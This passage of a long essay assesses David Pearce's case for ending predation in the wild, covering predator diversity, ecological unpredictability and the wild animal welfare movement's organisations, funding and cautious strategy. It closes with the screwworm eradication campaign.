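The paper also cites the theory of trophic cascades where it supports the argument, to show that predators already "play God" with ecosystems. It could be right both times if cascades are strong in some places and weak in others, but then someone has to find out where they are strong before removing the predators. If MacNulty's team is right, wolves affect Yellowstone less than many of their admirers believe, so Pearce would have less to replace there. His answer might be good enough in a well-staffed park with a few large herbivores.

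### How many predators there are

Most of the world lies outside well-staffed parks, and Pearce underestimates how many predator species live there. In his predator essay for BLTC, he writes that most of the 50,000 or so vertebrate species are vegetarian. He infers this from the fact that only about 10% of an organism's energy passes to whatever eats it. But that energy loss limits the total food available to predators, not the number of predator species that can share it.

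The surveys contradict Pearce's claim. *Functional Morphology of the Oral Jaws and Dentition Across Diverse Diets* (Hoover, Heras and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of herbivorous fish species at only 2 to 5%. Fish make up about half of all vertebrate species, so his claim could be true only if about 95% of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians lived on plants. But in all of these groups except amphibians, there are many more predator species than herbivores, according to KSL's *Not easy eating green* (2020).

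The widest survey is by Román-Palacios, Scholl and Wiens (2019), in *Evolution of diet across the animal tree of life*. They collected the diets of 1,087 kinds of animals, chosen so that each major group appeared in proportion to its number of species. About 63% were carnivorous. This figure mostly reflects arthropods, such as insects and spiders, which made up 85% of the sample, while chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, made up only 5%. According to the University of Arizona's *The Paleozoic Diet*, the researchers also counted animals that eat fungi or single-celled organisms as carnivores.

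Mammals vary widely, as *Establishing macroecological trait datasets* shows for land species:

| Group | Species | Carnivores | Herbivores | Omnivores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bats | 1,150 | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Shrews, moles and hedgehogs | 450 | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Order Carnivora (cats, dogs, bears and relatives) | 249 | 56% | 2% | 42% |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | 244 | 0% | 89% | 11% |

Bats and shrews mostly eat insects and other invertebrates, which gives Pearce a partial defence. He ranks animals by sentience, so a bat eating moths concerns him far less than a lion eating zebras. Someone who doubts that moths feel anything could leave most bats alone. But Pearce's final aim includes invertebrates. He told Dvorsky that the last unpleasant experience on Earth may be a tiny pain in some obscure marine invertebrate, a few centuries from now.

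Ending predation on that scale would be a different kind of project from reprogramming lions. Birds and bats limit the numbers of the insects they eat, so if they stopped, each insect species would need its own gene drive or something similar. Hoover and colleagues explain that even plant-eating fish are almost always carnivorous when young, because plants contain too little energy and protein for fast growth and a small gut can't process enough of them. So a herbivorised pike would probably still need animal food early in life.

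There is also less evolutionary precedent for carnivores becoming herbivores than the panda suggests. Plant-eating has evolved many times, but Román-Palacios and colleagues found that related animals tend to keep similar diets over very long periods. Many living carnivores may descend from an unbroken line of carnivores more than 800 million years old.

Pearce's case is stronger when he starts with lions, since he estimates that Africa has only about 30,000, many in isolated populations. He also argues that computers should be able to handle a well-run wildlife park because an ecosystem supports only five or six trophic levels, the steps from plants up to top predators. But one level can contain hundreds of species, and their effects on each other matter more than the number of levels.

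Managing even lions and antelopes would be complicated. *Shifting prey selection generates contrasting herbivore dynamics within a large-mammal predator-prey web*, a study whose abstract Pearce reproduces on one of his websites, followed lions through a period when their three main prey species were all harder to come by. The lions switched to rarer antelopes, and this was apparently the main reason those antelopes declined sharply. Managers might do less harm to the rarer antelopes than the lions did, but they would have to track the rainfall and every herd at once.

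### Whether anyone could predict the results

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, but only through interventions that there is some reason to expect will help. They argue that ecosystems are so complex that we have "no reason to predict that interventions would reduce, rather than exacerbate, suffering". If mice felt less pain, for example, they might take more risks and feed more owls, or they might thrive and then starve in greater numbers the next winter. Delon and Purves conclude that anyone who wants to intervene must first develop models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystem function and the animals' well-being.

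Pearce agrees about the models. In 2009 he called for an exhaustive computer search for side effects at every trophic level, and in his 2016 essay for BLTC he also proposed contained trials and reversal drives, but each of these safeguards has a gap.

A model used to plan interventions in ecosystems has to predict animals' well-being as well as their numbers, which requires quantifying experiences such as a vole's hunger. Even population numbers are hard to get right. Three decades after wolves returned to Yellowstone, researchers still disagree about how much they have helped the willows.

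A contained trial shows how the altered animals fare, but not most of their effects on the rest of the ecosystem. A few hundred low-pain mice in an enclosure won't change the number of owls in the county. An island would be a better test, though results from an island with mice and seabirds may not apply to the Serengeti.

A reversal drive could restore a gene over some generations, but it couldn't bring back a species that had died out in the meantime or undo other lasting changes. In the 1890s, the rinderpest virus killed huge numbers of large plant-eaters in East Africa, which let vegetation build up and fuel wildfires. The effects are still visible more than a century later, according to the University of British Columbia.

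Still, Delon and Purves's argument may prove too much. If an intervention's unknown side effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out on average and the direct benefit remains. Bruers and colleagues similarly say that herbivorisation might have unforeseen good effects too. This reasoning works well for vaccinating a herd, where the benefit is clear and no particular harm looks likely, but not for removing predators, where the main danger, a surge of hungry herbivores, is foreseeable.

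The objection is very strong against reprogramming whole species today but weak against treating sick elephants. It may also weaken with time, since Delon and Purves themselves describe the kind of evidence that would answer it.

### Zoos, domination and the value of wild nature

Conservationists usually try to protect species and ecosystems. Pearce's proposal, compassionate biology, would manage the same land for the well-being of individual animals. It is easy to confuse with compassionate conservation, and Pearce added to the confusion by once calling his own plan "Compassionate Conservation" in the 2016 essay.

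Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, explain the difference by comparing compassionate conservation to medicine. A doctor's aim is the patient's health, and the need for consent only limits how the doctor may pursue it. In the same way, compassionate conservationists keep the usual aims of conservation but limit the harm done in pursuing them. Some want quick-killing traps instead of slow poisons, while stricter ones reject killing altogether and prefer fertility control. Pearce would change the aim itself. When managers release wolves, he is concerned about what will happen to the elk, while a compassionate conservationist is concerned about whether the wolves suffered on the journey.

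A review in the conservation journal *Oryx* sets out criticisms of Pearce's side without endorsing them. One is that nobody can redesign nature piece by piece, because a benefit to one animal often harms its competitors, predators or scavengers. Even a vaccination programme might not improve welfare overall. Advocates answer that this is why the whole system must change. Critics reply that small steps won't achieve such a change, and that the finished system, with most interactions between species under control, would resemble a large zoo.

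Bruers and colleagues promise that herbivorisation would be slow and incremental, but a partial version, with some predators gone and others still hunting, might be worse than either no herbivorisation or complete herbivorisation. This is less of a problem for Pearce's elephant plan, which could be worthwhile even if nothing followed it.

Pearce responds to the comparison with zoos by saying that humans and other animals usually flourish best when they are neither wild nor locked up, but "free-living". People in a welfare state get vaccinations and emergency food without living in a cage, and an elephant with a tracking chip can still walk where it likes. This is a fair reply if the objection to zoos is confinement, but zookeepers also decide which animals breed, what they eat and which others they meet, and Pearce's managers would decide all of that too. He expects every cubic metre of the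 planet to be open to surveillance and micromanagement. An animal could be free-living in his sense and still depend on humans for nearly everything.

Some critics see the project as a colonial form of domination, in which a small, affluent and educated group, probably from the Global North, claims to know what is best for others. Others say that the wish to control nature helped cause the ecological crisis. Sandler and Palmer also mention Donaldson and Kymlicka's view that wild animals form sovereign communities, which humans have no right to reorganise.

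Pearce can point out that conservation already involves plenty of domination. Sandler and Palmer note that conservationists kill grey squirrels in Britain, cats and foxes in Australia, and rats, stoats and possums in New Zealand, sometimes by methods likely to cause severe suffering. Pearce also raises the possibility of United Nations oversight with some democratic accountability. This could protect the people who live alongside the animals, if they had a real say, but it would not satisfy critics who think humans should control less of nature, however kindly or democratically they do it.

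This dispute reflects a disagreement about what has value. In Sandler and Palmer's account, advocates of managing nature for welfare care about biodiversity and evolution only as far as they make lives better. Their opponents also value other things, including the history, beauty and wildness of a place, and think that managing for welfare alone would destroy much of this. Some also think that an animal's welfare includes behaving as its kind does, so a lion kept contented by an implant isn't necessarily doing well.

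Pearce again answers that only individuals have interests, but it doesn't follow that only interests matter. Bruers and colleagues say that in a burning museum one should save a baby before the *Mona Lisa*, because only the baby cares what happens to it. Most people would agree, but would also go back for the painting if they could. The example supports putting the zebra's suffering first, but it doesn't show that wildness has no weight of its own, and more research on zebras wouldn't show that either.

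Sandler and Palmer end by trying to reduce the welfare view to absurdity. If wild lives are very bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare outweighs other environmental values, then the fewer wild animals there are, the better. The massive loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then seem good. Brian Tomasik accepts something close to this conclusion, since he has argued that habitat loss generally reduces wild animal suffering.

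Pearce avoids this objection by denying that wild animal suffering is a hopeless problem. His 2016 essay lists "phasing out free-living non-human sentients altogether" as a separate option and rejects it in favour of compassionate biology. But he admits that his plan has little chance in the near term. Until it becomes possible, he needs another reason to regret the loss of a forest full of suffering animals, and the best one available to him is the hope of helping their descendants.

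### Whether wild lives are mostly bad

The reduction to absurdity also depends on wild lives being bad on the whole. Heather Browning and Walter Veit question this in *Positive wild animal welfare* (2023), which Sandler and Palmer cite for the doubt that wild animals fare as badly as advocates claim. In *Does Suffering Really Predominate in Wild Ecosystems?*, Buss (2024) argues that the claim that suffering predominates rests on unexamined assumptions about the quality of some animals' lives. Buss adds that even if those assumptions are right, calling an ecosystem bad for its animals requires further, controversial assumptions about how to add up moral claims across different animals.

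A rough calculation shows that the balance of good and bad days in animals' lives depends heavily on the assumptions. If an animal bears 50 young, of which 48 live for three miserable days each and two live for a year of mildly pleasant days, the total is 144 bad days and 730 good ones. The balance is then negative only if a bad day counts more than five times as much as a good one. For a fish that lays a million eggs, the same assumptions give an overwhelmingly negative balance, provided that the larvae feel anything.

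Biologists may one day find out when young animals become conscious and how long they take to die, but they can't discover whether a survivor's good year makes up for a sibling's death by starvation, which is Buss's second point. Someone who thinks a good year can't make up for such a death will still find nature terrible, even if most days in it are pleasant.

Pearce's main argument holds whether or not wild animals' lives are good on balance. It requires only that the suffocating zebra suffers and that humans could prevent it. If her life was otherwise good, she loses more by being killed. Bruers and colleagues even assume that predators' lives are good on balance when they argue against killing them.

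Other parts of Pearce's case would also be weaker if most wild animals were doing fairly well. He calls his project an application of classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, so preventing the birth of a happy lion or zebra would be a loss that something else must make up for. Large risks to an ecosystem would also be harder to defend, because animals that are doing fairly well have much more to lose from a mistake than animals that are already miserable.

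## Influence on the wild animal welfare movement

Most organised work on wild animal suffering has grown out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Pearce influenced this work early on, mainly by helping to convince people that life in the wild is terrible. There is much less evidence that he convinced them of his remedies.

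In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, describing effective altruism's four focus areas, named Peter Singer, Pearce and Brian Tomasik as major inspirations for people concerned with animal suffering. Writers on the movement's history also count Pearce, Tomasik and the Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta as its leading figures between 2005 and 2012, when the discussion spread from philosophy journals to the internet. These credits show that people read Pearce, but they don't show which of his ideas those readers adopted.

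### How Tomasik came to the subject

In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik writes that he realised animals matter morally when he read Singer's essays in May 2005. In July he read a book by the philosopher Bernard Rollin which mentioned that insects might be sentient, and the spider webs in his basement began to look horrible to him. By October he had written to Singer to ask whether a utilitarian would have to support destroying the rainforest if insects' lives were mostly bad.

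Tomasik also found *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, through a footnote in a paper on diet. No one pointed him to *The Hedonistic Imperative* until June 2006. He writes that it may have been "one of the last straws" in persuading him that the average life in the wild is far worse than no life.

Tomasik was already asking the central question eight months before he read Pearce. He remembers the manifesto's picture of how brutal nature is, but doesn't mention its plans for biotechnology. The two men later drew very different conclusions from that picture. Tomasik came to see habitat loss as generally good for wild animals, while Pearce wants to keep the animals and change their lives.

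Ng published his paper in the same year as Pearce's manifesto and was just as pessimistic about nature. He argued that suffering outweighs happiness because most species have more young than can survive. While Pearce proposed a technology, Ng proposed a science called welfare biology, which would study how well animals' lives go and what would improve them. Later organisations mostly followed Ng's plan.

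Horta joined the movement by chance. In early 2008 he wrote to Tomasik about citing an essay on vegetarianism, and Tomasik mentioned that he had also written about wild animals. Horta agreed that the subject was important and discussed it with friends in Spain and Latin America. Tomasik's account does not connect Horta's interest to Pearce.

In 2013 Horta founded the charity Animal Ethics with Leah McKelvie and Daniel Dorado, according to Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare* (2024), a survey of five organisations. Animal Ethics tries to spread the view that all suffering matters, regardless of species or cause. Pearce holds that view, but other critics of speciesism have held it too, and it doesn't depend on any belief about gene editing.

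### Building a science first

The Effective Altruism Foundation started a project called Wild-Animal Suffering Research in 2016, and another group, Utility Farm, followed in 2017. According to *Wild Animal Initiative*, an entry in an effective altruism wiki, the two merged to form the organization of that name. Wild Animal Initiative dates its founding to January 2019. In June 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $3.5 million, the largest early grant, for projects related to welfare biology, the field that Ng had named.

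Meyer Shorb (2025), in *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026*, reports that Open Philanthropy once supplied more than half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget but no longer funds wild animal welfare. The organization nevertheless budgeted $3.77 million for 2025 and aimed for $4.1 million in 2026. Animal Charity Evaluators, which looks for the most effective animal charities, recommended it every year from 2020 to 2025.

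The field is still small. In *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* (2026), the five groups estimate they could use an additional $3.16 million to $8.23 million well in 2027. Wild Animal Initiative already receives most of the groups' funding.

Its strategy is to build an academic field before trying to help animals on a large scale. Rethink Priorities explains that the movement first needs to know how to measure wild animals' welfare and what affects it. The movement also needs technology that can help many animals without doing unexpected harm, and the consent of governments and other people who could block it.

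For now, the movement focuses mainly on measuring welfare. Wild Animal Initiative's researchers have developed a measure called welfare expectancy, which combines data on welfare at different ages into an estimate for a whole life. Researchers would need something like this to find out whether wild lives are mostly bad, and to tell whether Pearce's proposals would help, for example whether a mouse that feels less pain lives better.

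Hecht (2026), in *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building*, describes a new series of grants that leads from basic research to action:

1. A Seed Grant pays for early work on a species whose biology and problems scientists poorly understand.
2. A Validation Grant tests whether something researchers can measure in the wild really indicates welfare.
3. A Welfare Ecology Grant uses validated measures to study what makes the animals' lives better or worse.
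4. An Intervention Grant supports work on a way to help them.

Hecht expects most research programmes to need several grants of the third kind before they reach the fourth. One existing project already comes close to an intervention trial. Its researchers are deworming some wild mice and expect their welfare to improve.

Rodent contraception is the best example of a practical goal. Wild Animal Initiative wants to run a research competition, which it expects to cost $1 million to $3 million, to find a replacement for rodent poisons. Pearce would use contraception to replace the natural checks on populations, whereas Wild Animal Initiative would use it where people already control the animals by killing them. Its plan would therefore reduce suffering without requiring humans to manage more of nature than they do now.

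Critics within effective altruism are losing patience. One commented on Hecht's post that after seven years and many millions of dollars, Wild Animal Initiative couldn't point to any animals whose lives it had improved. Hecht acknowledges that most of the funded projects haven't published results and that few have built on one another. In the forum discussion *When does research become impact* (2025), Wild Animal Initiative answers that it never set out to find quick interventions. A former employee suggested that cheap rodent contraceptives could be ready for wide use within five to eight years.

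The answer is fair, but it makes the strategy hard to judge, because almost any lack of results is compatible with a long-term plan. Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 review, *Wild Animal Initiative*, couldn't reliably estimate the suffering prevented per dollar. The reviewers counted outputs instead, and estimated that $1 million pays for about five completed projects by grantees, one newly validated measure of welfare, and some papers and training. They were persuaded mainly by the reasoning behind the strategy. They also noted that policymakers and advocates would have to act on the research, and that Wild Animal Initiative can't make them.

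### What the organisations say about predators

Animal Charity Evaluators lists predation, along with disease and hunger, as a cause of painful death in the wild. But Rethink Priorities describes no strategies that involve removing predators or turning them into plant eaters. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the five organisations, the only interventions any of them funded were small, such as promoting bird-safe glass and opposing cruel culls of pigeons.

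Rethink Priorities describes them as open in principle to reducing natural harms as well as those that humans cause. Their caution has more to do with knowledge and public image than with a belief that humans should leave nature alone. They give these reasons for caution about large interventions in general, but the reasons apply especially to interventions on predators.

One reason for caution is that nobody can yet predict the results of intervention well enough. Wild Animal Initiative told Rethink Priorities that ecologists can't currently model the welfare of every species in an ecosystem. The organisations are especially wary of irreversible measures, since better knowledge might later show they were a mistake. Herbivorisation, which Pearce and his co-authors defended in 2024, would have to address both concerns.

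Public image may matter just as much. Animal Ethics advises its supporters that, as a general rule, "it might be better not to address" very controversial methods. The leaders of New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program prefer to focus on work other people will find sympathetic, such as undoing harm that humans have caused. The movement also needs biologists to do its research, and biologists who have spent years protecting wolves are unlikely to join a campaign to eliminate them.

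In *The emerging field of wild animal welfare science*, published in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, Elliott, Graham and several co-authors (2026) describe what the movement offers biologists instead. They present the field as a source of new knowledge about how wild animals feel and as a way to help them "thrive as well as survive" in a world that humans have changed. Their case does not depend on the belief that nature is terrible.

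Pearce instead talks openly about distant options, because he thinks people stop listening when help sounds impossible. He may be right about people who already care and have given up hope, but the organisations are probably right that the scientists they need now could easily dismiss the whole subject because of one sentence about reprogramming lions.

But saying little is also risky. Rethink Priorities note that commentators have already criticised effective altruists' enthusiasm for reducing wild animal populations. Pearce states his aims openly, but people may trust an organisation less if they find out that it is open to drastic measures in principle and avoids discussing them.

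### Two advocates of editing wild animals

The philosopher Kyle Johannsen comes closer to Pearce than any of these organisations. In *Wild Animal Ethics*, he argues for editing the genes of animals that have many young, so that they could still feel pain but would no longer suffer from it. He compares this to giving them a permanent painkiller. Pearce's low-pain proposal has the same aim, but Johannsen distinguishes more sharply between the sensation of pain, which warns an animal of injury, and the unpleasantness that comes with it.

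Pearce had the general idea first. In 1995 he predicted that the vertebrate genome would be rewritten, and one advocate of gene editing within effective altruism calls him the founder of this line of thought. Johannsen may still have arrived at the proposal independently, as could anyone who worries about wild animal suffering and hears about gene drives.

Kevin Esvelt, the gene drive researcher, apparently arrived at a similar view through a different argument. His 2018 essay on whether humans have a duty to edit wild creatures starts from Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom any passer-by could save. Esvelt moves the child to a lake, where only someone who can swim is responsible for a rescue. He argues that humans are now learning to swim, because gene drives give them power over natural suffering that they never had.

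This is nearly the same principle as Pearce's "with power comes complicity", but Esvelt credits Singer and doesn't mention Pearce. He also applies it to a much easier target than the lion.

### The screwworm campaign

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. The larvae eat living flesh for about a week, and the growing wound attracts more flies. Untreated animals often die. The United States got rid of the fly by 1966 (Gibbs 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*) and then helped its neighbours push it south to Panama. Workers released huge numbers of sterile males, and the wild females that mated with them had no young.

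Governments did this to protect cattle, but Esvelt thinks it may have been one of the greatest victories for animal well-being. He would use a gene drive, along with conventional methods, to remove the fly from South America too, while keeping a captive population fed on dead meat.

*Potentially actionable opportunity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Esvelt's estimate of the benefit of eradicating the screwworm. He assumes that screwworms attack a billion animals a year and would otherwise survive for another million years, which gives 10<sup>15</sup> victims. Another century of factory farming would affect about 10<sup>13</sup> chickens and pigs. He concludes that eradication matters more for animals than ending factory farming tomorrow, unless a farmed chicken's life is 100 times worse than being eaten alive by maggots.

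The comparison depends almost entirely on its two different time spans. Over the same hundred years, the screwworm would have 10<sup>11</sup> victims, a hundredth of the number on farms. Esvelt's conclusion holds only if factory farming would end within about a century anyway and nobody would otherwise eradicate the screwworm for a million years.

Even the estimate of a billion victims a year is uncertain. A critic of the campaign points out that small mammals make up most of the wild mammals in South America, and hardly anyone has measured how often screwworms infest them. The evidence includes a 1937 North American study that found screwworms in 12 of 298 wild rabbits. The critic also warns that healthier herds could encourage ranchers to clear more forest. Still, each infested animal suffers so severely that eradication could be worthwhile even if there are far fewer victims than estimated.

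Esvelt influenced the campaign through a podcast interview, which *Policy advocacy for eradicating screwworm* credits for the idea. That earlier forum post called for someone to take up the cause, and a group of volunteers then announced a campaign in *Launching Screwworm-Free Future*, which doesn't mention Pearce. They estimated that they could spare about 100 animals an excruciating death for each dollar, but called the figure extremely uncertain. They also reported that Wild Animal Initiative planned to fund research on how eradication would affect welfare.

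Screwworm Free Future became a formal organisation in 2025. Its director, Maximillian Seunik, said in the Gene Drive Network's *A Conversation with Maximillian Seunik, Screwworm Free Future* (2026) that gene drives are a longer-term prospect that would first need regulatory approval, steady funding and studies of the ecological effects. Much of his case is economic. Brazil's cattle industry alone probably loses around half a billion dollars a year to screwworm.

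Meanwhile, the fly has broken through the barrier in Panama and returned north through Central America and Mexico. In June 2026 it caused the first case in US livestock in 60 years. Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, reported 128 confirmed cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November. At the end of the month, Davies (2026), in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies*, reported that there were too few sterile flies to fight the outbreak. In early December, Scott (2026), in *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico*, described restrictions on moving livestock in the three states.

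The outbreak gives governments a strong reason to act, but their concern is for cattle. Even ethicists who support eradication don't necessarily share Pearce's view of wild animals. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* treats the screwworm as a leading candidate for complete extinction in the wild. In The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species*, members of the group behind that paper write that most of them came to support extinction, moved most by the suffering of domestic animals. They think humans probably don't have the same duty to wild animals.
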